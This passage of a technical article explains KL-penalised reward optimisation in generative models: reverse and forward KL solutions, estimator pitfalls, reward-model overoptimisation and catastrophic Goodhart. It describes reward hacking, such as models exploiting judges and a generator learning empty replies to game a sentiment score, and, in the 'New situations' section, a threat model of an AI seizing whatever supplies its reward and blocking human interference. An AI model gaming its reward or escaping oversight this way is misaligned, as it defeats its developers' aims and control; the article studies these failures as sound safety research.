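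They tested this on prompts whose results split almost evenly between two versions, such as an animal facing left or right. Starting from zero noise sometimes produced badly flawed images, so they approximated the central image by starting from ordinary noise without its coarse patterns, which determine the layout. As guidance increased, a larger share of results matched the version in that image, though some variety remained at the highest settings. So the layout can become more standard while the class's features become more extreme, and someone checking only the layout might think the images are typical.

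### Remedies for excessive guidance

Lowering w is the simplest remedy, but it weakens the match with the prompt. Other methods try to keep the match while reducing the damage.

Guidance can be applied for only part of the process. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) found guidance harmful at high noise, useful in the middle and largely unnecessary at low noise. Restricting it to the middle improved a leading ImageNet model's FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 1.81 to 1.40. In a one-dimensional example with exact directions, early guidance erased one of a class's two peaks, and switching it off at high noise restored both. Pavasovic and colleagues found early guidance harmless for classes with a single peak, but this example shows that it can do harm when a class has two.

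Another method, autoguidance, replaces the general model with a weaker version of the main one. The difference between the two then points away from the weaker model's mistakes more than away from other classes. Pavasovic and colleagues cite Karras and colleagues (2024), who found that guiding with a smaller, less trained version improved quality without reducing variety.

Several methods alter the guided step itself. Jin and colleagues rotate the estimated image towards the prompt instead of extrapolating, which limits the estimate's length to √2 times that of the ordinary class estimate. Adaptive Projected Guidance weakens the part of the step associated with oversaturation. In tests by Metzer and colleagues, it improved the trade-off between alignment and drift on two FLUX.2 models but made little difference on simpler ones. Luo and colleagues propose filtering out the looping errors,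 which in theory stops guidance from activating them. Their evidence on real images is a visual comparison on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images.

Feynman–Kac correctors are designed to sample from the intended distribution directly. They run many samples together, weight each one, and copy or discard samples according to the weights. In the bell-curve example at w = 3, a perfect corrector would reduce the median from 2.3 to 1.5. The class's own median is 1, so a builder who wants ordinary examples would still have to lower w.

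## Penalising drift while optimising a score

Guidance steers a finished model while it generates. Developers can also train the model itself to produce higher-scoring outputs. The score r(x) is usually a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what they really want. To limit the damage from its mistakes, developers commonly subtract a penalty for drift, as described earlier, and maximise

(average of r(x) over samples from q) − β × (divergence between q and p)

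Here p is the model before this training, q is the model after it, and β sets the price of drifting away from p.

Without the penalty, the best q puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the score were perfect and training explored every possible output. Someone who asks a model for stories doesn't want the same story every time, even if it is the best one. If several outputs tie for the top score, any division of probability among them scores equally well, including giving it all to one of them. In practice, training on a score alone has made text less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

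### The reverse-KL solution

With reverse KL as the penalty, the objective is

Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ q(x) log( q(x) / [ p(x) exp(r(x)/β) ] )

The products p(x) exp(r(x)/β) don't generally sum to 1, so let Z be their sum and define

q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(q‖q*). Only the second term depends on q, and it reaches its maximum, zero, when q equals q*. The best generator is therefore q*, which is the reference with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Raising an output's score by β multiplies its weight before rescaling by e, about 2.7.

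Two reverse KLs appear in this derivation. The penalty measures divergence from p, while training as a whole minimises divergence from q*.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as Bayesian updating. The reference p is the prior belief about what a good output looks like, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the score, and q* is the posterior. If one output scores 0.5 higher than another and β is 0.1, the evidence multiplies the odds in its favour by e^5, or about 148. Halving β squares that factor to about 22,000, which has the same effect as adding a second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength. That is reasonable only if the score is reliable enough to justify the extra weight, and scores learned from human comparisons often aren't. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. They also concede that the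 Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β.

The view does separate choosing a bad target from approximating a good one badly. More training or a larger model improves only the approximation, so if the score is wrong, either one brings the generator closer to the wrong target.

### Three outcomes

Suppose a generator can produce an ordinary output, an unusual but good one, and a harmful edge case that wrongly gets the highest score. The table gives the exact solutions for several penalties.

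| | Ordinary | Unusual but good | Harmful edge case | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | |
| Reference | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.510 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 75.9% | 22.9% | 1.25% | 0.529 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.05 | 23.4% | 19.2% | 57.3% | 0.806 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.472 | 84.8% | 11.8% | 3.5% | 0.529 |

At β = 0.1, the reverse-KL penalty more than doubles the share of the good unusual output, as the developer hoped, but it also makes the edge case 125 times as likely as before. Halving β makes the edge case the most common output. A developer watching only the average score would see it rise from 0.529 to 0.806 and might think the model had improved.

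No value of β makes the good unusual output the most common one. Its share peaks at about 29%, near β = 0.065, where the edge case already has about 14%. The penalty can slow the move towards the edge case, but it can't separate mistaken high scores from correct ones, because it uses only the reference probability. If β is small enough, a score that is 0.5 higher outweighs a reference probability of 1 in 10,000.

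These results assume perfect optimisation. A real training run can reinforce the edge case only after sampling it, which might take thousands of attempts at first. The example is also mild because its scores never exceed 1.0, whereas a score with heavy-tailed errors can overrate an output by far more.

### The forward-KL solution

Some developers use forward KL instead, hoping that a mass-covering penalty will preserve variety. The part of the objective that depends on q is then

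Σ q(x) r(x) + β Σ p(x) log q(x)

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so every output in the reference's support must have the same marginal value. Differentiating with respect to q(x) gives that value as r(x) + βp(x)/q(x). Setting it equal to a constant Λ and solving for q gives

q(x) = β p(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is larger than every score and makes the probabilities sum to 1. An output's probability now grows without limit as its score approaches Λ, whereas moderate differences in score have little effect.

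The forward-KL row of the table uses the β that gives the same average score as reverse KL at β = 0.1. At that score, forward KL gives the edge case nearly three times as much probability as reverse KL does (3.5% instead of 1.25%) and hardly increases the probability of the good unusual output. Halving β raises the edge case's probability to 52%, so this penalty also has a sudden transition.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that the forward-KL solution can even put probability where p is zero. This happens when the best score outside the reference's support is higher than any inside it and β is small enough. Suppose the reference never produces the edge case, and produces the other two outputs 90% and 10% of the time. With β = 0.472, the formula with Λ = 1 assigns those two only

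0.472 × (0.9/0.5 + 0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.968

and the remaining 3.2% goes to the edge case. Reverse KL gives it nothing at any β.

Language models never give an output exactly zero probability, but a very small probability has almost the same effect. If the reference produced the edge case once in a trillion samples, a model optimised with forward KL at this β would still produce it about 3.2% of the time, while one optimised with reverse KL at β = 0.1 would produce it about once in eight billion samples. Forward KL is therefore a poor defence against new behaviour that scores well.

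### Why β usually matters more than direction

GX-Chen and colleagues base their case for β over direction on a comparison of two outputs, a and b, under the reverse-KL solution. Z cancels, leaving

log( q(a)/q(b) ) = log( p(a)/p(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

If the reference gives equal probability to two outputs, such as two essays of nearly equal quality, a small difference in score can make the optimised model produce almost only the higher-scoring one. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a lead of 0.1 makes that output e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other.

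If two outputs have equal scores, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference. Scores are usually equal in this way in mathematics, where an automatic checker gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. A correct method that was 15 times rarer than another correct method stays 15 times rarer, whatever the value of β. The forward-KL solution also preserves this ratio, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally scored outputs by the same factor.

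When both the scores and the reference probabilities differ, the two outputs are equally likely at

β = ( r(a) − r(b) ) / ( log p(b) − log p(a) )

In the three-outcome example, the edge case becomes as likely as the ordinary output when β is 0.5/log 9,000, or about 0.055. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, including two high-scoring groups. The formula predicted that the generator would switch from the more familiar group to the higher-scoring one at β of about 0.13, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

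They also prove that training with a forward-KL penalty isn't equivalent to minimising forward KL to any fixed target. The penalty pushes the model to cover the reference, which is different from covering all the good answers. Their 2026 conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, concludes that when the penalty is weak or scores are equal, both forward and reverse KL tend to concentrate the target on a single high-scoring region.

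This explains why a generator may favour one answer, but it cannot explain all the variety that models lose. If scores are 1 or 0, every correct answer to a training problem becomes more likely by the same factor at the optimum, so the chance of solving that problem within many attempts can only go up. Yet trained models often solve fewer problems in many attempts than the originals did, as in the Lean experiments above. Some of the loss must therefore come from training that misses the optimum, or from how training changes the model's answers to new problems.

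*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that policies in several fields often settle on a few of many equally rewarded outcomes. If the penalty weight β is zero, the objective does not discourage this, because every mixture of correct answers is optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when a model cannot represent the target distribution, a small β makes any gain in correctness outweigh closeness to the original model.

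### Changing the scores to keep more answers

If the target is the problem, a developer can choose a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold for a good score and picks z, the output above the threshold that is most probable under the reference. Every output x above the threshold then receives the new score

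r(z) + β ( log p(z) − log p(x) )

Putting the modified score into p(x) exp(r/β) cancels p(x) for outputs above the threshold, so they all end up with the same probability. Outputs below the threshold keep their old scores. During training, the method modifies scores within each batch of samples and needs no separate measure of diversity.

In a simple test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number scored 1 if it was in the right format. Under ordinary training with a reverse-KL penalty, all but one run came to produce a single number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still used the correct format. Under forward KL, MARA also gave more variety at a similar level of correctness.

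They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests from real users. One reward model supplied the training score, and another, not used in training, rated the answers to separate test questions. The table includes RLOO, the ordinary algorithm to which they added MARA. "Distinct answers" is the average number of functionally different answers per set of samples.

| Training | Training score | Separate reward model | Distinct answers |
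|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The gains on the separate reward model suggest that MARA did more than exploit the first one. The evidence on diversity is weaker. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the difference between the two directions could be due to chance. A meaning-based measure of diversity also fell below the original model's level in every trained version.

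The third test was in drug discovery, where a model proposes molecules and a simulation scores how well they bind and how easily chemists could make them. Adding MARA to an established method, REINVENT, raised the average number of distinct high-scoring molecules by 4% to 12% across two tasks and two thresholds. Broader measures of structural diversity stayed about the same.

MARA is safe only if every output above the threshold is actually good. With β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.6, it would raise the edge case in the three-outcome example from 1.25% to 18.8%, the same share as the good unusual output. With a threshold of 0.5, each of the three outcomes would get a third. This happens because MARA discards the information that the edge case was rare, and only that rarity kept its share low. If β is already too small, MARA can help a little, reducing the edge case from 57% to 31% at β = 0.05.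 It is best suited to tasks with a reliable checker, such as one that verifies mathematical proofs.

### Experiments on direction

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite, that reverse KL is a primary cause of lost variety. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write SQL database queries, using problems from the BIRD collection. They tested it on BIRD, on Spider, which has queries for other databases, and on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The mathematics column averages six tests that allowed between 8 and 64 attempts.

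| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The direction of KL made almost no difference on the task the model was trained for, but it made a large difference on other tasks. The forward-KL model kept its skill at mathematics, while the reverse-KL model did worse than one trained with no penalty. Another experiment started with a model that wrote SQL answers in five styles. After training with reverse KL, most answers used one style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture.

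But the two versions differed in more than the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse-KL version applied its penalty to all problems, using the new model's own answers. The forward-KL version applied no penalty to hard problems, and on problems the original model nearly always solved, it trained the new model to reproduce correct answers saved from the original. The researchers describe this as a kind of rehearsal. It prevents forgetting effectively, but the benefit may come from the saved answers, the lack of a penalty on hard problems, or forward KL.

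The choice of which problems to penalise affects the results even when the divergence stays the same. In one test, the researchers applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to the whole dataset rather than part of it. Success within 16 attempts on BIRD rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, above the original model, but success on a single attempt fell from 62.8% to 57.4%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also attribute the lack of variety to reverse KL. They argue that ordinary training without an entropy bonus minimises reverse KL to a target that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. But forward KL to that target would have the same optimum, so the lack of variety comes from the target, as GX-Chen and colleagues would predict.

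Their remedy changes the target by adding an extra loss. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and the loss pushes its relative preferences among them towards shares proportional to exp(r/α), where α acts as a temperature. They present this as an approximation to forward KL, but for stability the loss is the squared difference between the model's shares and the target shares. On hard optimisation puzzles presented as images, such as finding short routes, the method scored 43.1% for solution quality, against 38.4% for GRPO. It also raised average accuracy on mathematics from 42.5% to 44.5%.

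A variant with Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 38.6% on the puzzles, barely above GRPO, so a mass-covering divergence was not enough by itself. The main method also ended with lower entropy than GRPO, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* interprets as structured diversity. Its better solutions are a gain, but they are only indirect evidence of variety. The method also carries a risk, because the target shares depend only on the scores. If α is 1 and a group contains each of the three example outcomes once, the harmful edge case has the largest target share, 44%, however rare it was under the reference.

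A more direct comparison favours reverse KL. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with each direction of the KL penalty. With the same type of estimator, reverse KL solved more problems within 16 attempts on five of six tests, averaging 52.4% against 47.8%, although a mass-covering penalty should have its advantage when the model gets many attempts. The researchers suggest that forward KL kept the model's answers more random than was useful. However, they tested only one small model, and changing the estimator affected the results more than changing the direction did. Subtracting a rough average from the reverse-KL penalty lowered its score on one of the tests, MATH500, from 84.8% to 68.3%.

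Together, the experiments support rehearsing old answers to keep old skills. They don't show that switching the penalty from reverse to forward KL reliably preserves variety, and none of them tests whether the switch keeps a generator from producing harmful outputs that score well.

### When the code implements a different penalty

A developer can choose reverse KL and still train with something else. The sum over all possible texts is far too long to compute, so training programs estimate the KL from samples. With t = q(x)/p(x), two common estimators are

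k1 = log t

k3 = 1/t − 1 + log t

Both estimators average to the reverse KL over samples from q, because the average of 1/t is Σ p(x) = 1. Many developers prefer k3 because it is less noisy and never negative.

Training uses the penalty's gradient, and a correct estimate of the penalty's value doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. Changing the model alters both the value of log t for each sample and how often each sample appears. If the estimator goes directly into the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in log t.

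For k1, the remaining slope at each sample is the slope of log q(x). Its average over q is the slope of Σ q(x), which is zero because the sum is always 1. The penalty then adds noise without limiting drift. For k3, the average is the slope of −Σ p(x) log q(x), which is also the slope of forward KL. In longer texts, this holds for each token, given the text the model has already written.

The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the score and treat it as a fixed number. This gives the correct slope for k1. For k3 it gives the slope of reverse KL minus forward KL, so training rewards the model for abandoning things the reference model does. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried all four combinations on language models learning mathematics.

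| Estimator | Where the program puts it | What it penalises, for a single choice | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | score | reverse KL | stable |
| k1 | loss | nothing, on average | unstable |
| k3 | score | reverse KL minus forward KL | collapsed |
| k3 | loss, as in GRPO | forward KL | stable |

The last row is the most misleading because training looks normal. Suppose a developer sets β = 0.1 in the three-outcome example, expecting reverse KL to keep the edge case's probability at 1.25%. If the program puts k3 in the loss, the solution is instead the forward KL solution at β = 0.1, which gives the edge case a probability of 79.5%.

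Shah and colleagues found that putting k1 in the score produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. But Yao and colleagues found that subtracting the penalty from the score in GRPO made training collapse at all three model sizes they tried. The two results are compatible because the methods process scores differently. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, so a penalty included in the score changes both the average and the standard deviation. Shah and colleagues used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

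Yao and colleagues instead add the penalty after this step. They also penalise each token for drift in all the tokens that follow, since an early word affects everything the model writes later. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this raised success within 16 attempts on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition to 45.2%, from 22.0% with the usual penalty in the loss. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it lowered success from 50.9% to 42.2%, so the correct slope doesn't guarantee a better model.

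Training programs often save time by using samples from a slightly older version of the model, but then none of the four combinations of direction and estimator gives the exact gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reweight the samples for each combination to correct this.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the effective strength of β from one problem to the next. If the model solves a problem half the time, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the weight of the score. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and the weight increases tenfold. A penalty in the loss stays the same, so the same β restrains the model about five times less on the harder problem.

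## Finding where a KL penalty fails: extreme scores and permissive references

A KL penalty can fail even when it is implemented correctly. The usual symptom is overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. Measuring this with people is expensive because they would have to rate samples throughout every training run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

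They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed the language model itself. Best-of-n sampling left it unchanged, drew n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers calculated the reverse KL of best-of-n from the original model as

log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising as the KL grew, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

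Best-of-n: d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times. A developer who goes that far loses all the gains from training. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

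Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, the gold score keeps rising, half as much as the proxy does. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

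### What the penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but the gold score still depended only on the KL. The penalty kept the model closer to the original, much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a penalty can help a developer stop near the peak gold score but cannot raise that peak, and the developer still has to find the KL at which it occurs.

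The KL at the peak varies. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning reached its peak at a far higher KL than best-of-n did. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, without a penalty, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was badly overoptimised at KL values that did not make a smaller or a larger model collapse. Well-tuned KL penalties kept training stable in these tests, so the penalty can be useful even though no single KL limit suits every model.

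The safe amount of KL also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that grows roughly with

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL allowed and M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further guaranteed gain. They tested how the peak depends on M by training proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the gold scores, and the formula fitted well. By this rule, five hundred times as much data only about doubles the KL that a developer can usefully allow.

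Overoptimisation has persisted in newer systems. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall with methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found that scores on outside benchmarks for clinical counselling and creative writing eventually fell while the reward model's score kept rising. They got better results by having a language model look for newly exploited flaws during training and write penalties for them.

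In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that had learned to imitate the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Every run ended with similar exploitation of the judge. A large enough weight would have prevented this by keeping the model almost unchanged, but the model would then have learned very little.

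### Scores with extreme errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when limiting KL also limits the damage from a flawed score. They treated the score as an output's true value plus an error, and found that whether the limit works depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−ct) as t grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a bell curve.

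They prove in Theorem 1 that if the reference's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target mean score and any KL limit above zero, some generator reaches the target within the limit.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, which makes the average error 2. The reference then produces an error above 10,000 once in 100 million outputs. Let the generator produce such outputs 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference. This raises the mean score by about 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 at the very least, and the reverse KL is only

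0.001 log(0.001/10^-8) + 0.999 log 0.999 ≈ 0.01

The actual gain is about 20, because errors above 10,000 average 20,000 in this distribution. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| Error above | Share under the reference | Share under the generator | Rise in mean score | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 20 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 20 | 0.01 |
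| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |

The same gain in the mean requires less KL divergence as the errors get larger. An error a hundred times as large can occur a hundredth as often and still add as much to the mean. It is far less likely under the reference, but KL divergence depends on that probability only through its logarithm. The gain can even grow while the KL divergence shrinks. If one output in 100 million has an error above 10 billion, the mean rises by 200 with a reverse KL of about 0.0000003.

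The outputs hardly improve. In the 10,000 case, at least 99.9% of them are the same as before, and the rest score highly because of errors in their scores. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Increasing the penalty weight β does not remove the problem. The solution under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), and when scores are heavy-tailed, these products sum to infinity for every β. No best generator exists, because a change to the generator can always raise the score by more than it raises the penalty.

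Light-tailed scores behave very differently. If a score is normally distributed under the reference, a reverse KL of K can raise its mean by at most √(2K) standard deviations, by the same argument that Aouad and colleagues use for true rewards. A reverse KL of 0.01 can therefore raise the mean by at most 0.14 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the best generator's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then at β = 0.5 the best generator raises both means to 2, at a reverse KL of 4. Half of the rise in the score is real improvement and half is error, and halving β doubles both gains.

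Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V follows a bell curve with variance 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the error follows a bell curve with variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every V. But about one output in 800 has V between −1 and 1 and still scores above 6 because of error, while only one in a billion has V above 6. Choosing outputs with ever higher scores therefore never raises the average V above 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because outputs with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score than those with lower V.

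Heavy-tailed errors also cause problems without a KL penalty. Suppose a developer picks at random among the outputs that score above some threshold. If the error is independent of the true value, and its tail is both sufficiently heavy and much heavier than the true value's, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to the reference's average. This happens because nearly every output that passes a very high threshold does so because of a very large error.

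### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret but still consistent with a light tail. The Pythia model's scores for random strings also looked light-tailed.

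Sampling rarely finds extreme outputs, so the researchers also used a search program to look for strings that the Starling model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's usual texts. The chat model gave this string a log-probability of about −1,340. A generator that produced it 1% of the time would have a reverse KL of about 13.35 but would raise the mean score by only 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0257, which does not match its formula.) With the same KL, best-of-n could choose from about 1.7 million samples. Exploiting this flaw in the way Theorem 1 describes would therefore require far too large a KL, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

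In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to a power between 6 and 10 and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but the order of the answers stays the same. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores with a KL penalty and rated its answers with a stronger reward model. The ratings rose and then collapsed during training.

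Their second experiment left the scores unaltered and used an attack that lets the generator search for token sequences that a reward model overrates, even if the text is nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew and ratings from a separate reward model eventually fell. In both experiments, a stronger penalty on large density ratios made the ratings level off instead of falling. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may therefore have a heavier tail once a generator attacks it.

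Heavy tails cannot explain every case of overoptimisation. The judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments gave scores from 0 to 9, so its errors were bounded, yet the model exploited it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues measured came from errors that depend on the true value, though the reward models in that study may also have had heavier tails than the open reward models.

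Even with heavy tails, training may not find the generators that Theorem 1 describes. In the example with errors above 10,000, it would take about 100 million samples from the reference to produce one such output. Reinforcement learning can find such outputs sooner if smaller errors lead towards larger ones. Developers can also cap the score, which rules out unbounded errors but may distort the task. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward would receive the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

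### A reference that only imitates

A KL penalty keeps a generator close to its reference, so it also preserves the reference's faults. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports an experiment in which training without a penalty made cheating rarer among the answers that passed an automatic check. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.3 cancelled this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the model back towards its original mix of answers.

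The reference is usually a model trained to imitate people. Its builders may trust the people but have only the imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to whoever it imitates. Suppose trusted people never take some dangerous action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. If the generator copies the imitator exactly, the divergences are:

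| Divergence | Value | What keeps it small |
|---|---|---|
| KL(people‖imitator) | 0.01 | training the imitator |
| KL(generator‖imitator) | 0 | the KL penalty |
| KL(generator‖people) | infinite | nothing |

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for three distributions, the KL divergences between two of the pairs can be arbitrarily small while the divergence between the remaining pair is infinite.

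A KL penalty can fail because likelihood training minimises forward KL, which penalises the imitator very little for adding behaviour that people never show. The reverse-KL penalty then permits this behaviour, and a generator optimising a score can make it more common. If the imitator takes a dangerous action 1% of the time, a generator with a KL budget of 1 nat could take it about 36% of the time, and one with a budget of 4.6 nats could take it every time.

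### New situations

The mismatch matters because more data may not eliminate the imitator's errors. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator stays permissive in new situations. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no computer can carry out exactly. It gives every program that might describe how people behave a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. After each observation it raises the weight of the programs that predicted well, and it predicts by taking a weighted average over all the programs.

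Take an event that has never happened before, such as the arrival of a new kind of message. For every program that describes human behaviour, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until the event and then earns as much reward as possible. The extra code, which is Δ bits long, has to describe the event, the reward and a method of planning.

The longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Both have made the same predictions so far, so past data has not changed the ratio between their weights. So when the event happens, programs that switch to pursuing reward hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.

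A generator can make the same switch. Its behaviour is at most 2^Δ times as likely under the generator as under the imitator, so its total reverse KL is at most Δ log 2, or about 0.69Δ. This bound holds however long the generator keeps pursuing reward, because the KL comes from making the switch. If Δ were 30, the imitator would make the switch only about once in a billion samples, but the generator could make it with a KL of about 21.

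More training data helps very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

The theorem shows what a KL limit permits, but it does not establish that training would find the switch. The result is dangerous only if a near-maximal reward is a bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, because a capable system might get the most reward by taking control of whatever supplies the reward and preventing people from interfering.

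### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. The generator wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's replies. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the generator's reward was the sum of these scores. The researchers also used the original Mixtral as the reference and limited the total reverse KL of each conversation to 10 or 20.

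The generator learned to give empty replies as the teacher. The student then also tended to give empty replies, each of which received a neutral score of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20, the generator used much of the budget on the first few empty lines, after which Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them. The generator also used some of the budget to switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 was too small to allow the change of spacing, and the generator kept the conversation silent less reliably.

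Continued silence incurs little KL penalty, which resembles the repetition that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2. After several empty lines, a predictor can reasonably assign a high probability to another, even if a real teacher would have spoken by then.

GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's conversations over those produced under a KL budget of 10 in 84.7% of pairs, and over those produced under a budget of 20 in 88.7%. Cohen and colleagues note that if a generator always does something, a reverse KL of 10 means the reference does it at least once in about 22,000 samples. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the generator was probably further from real conversations than from Mixtral.

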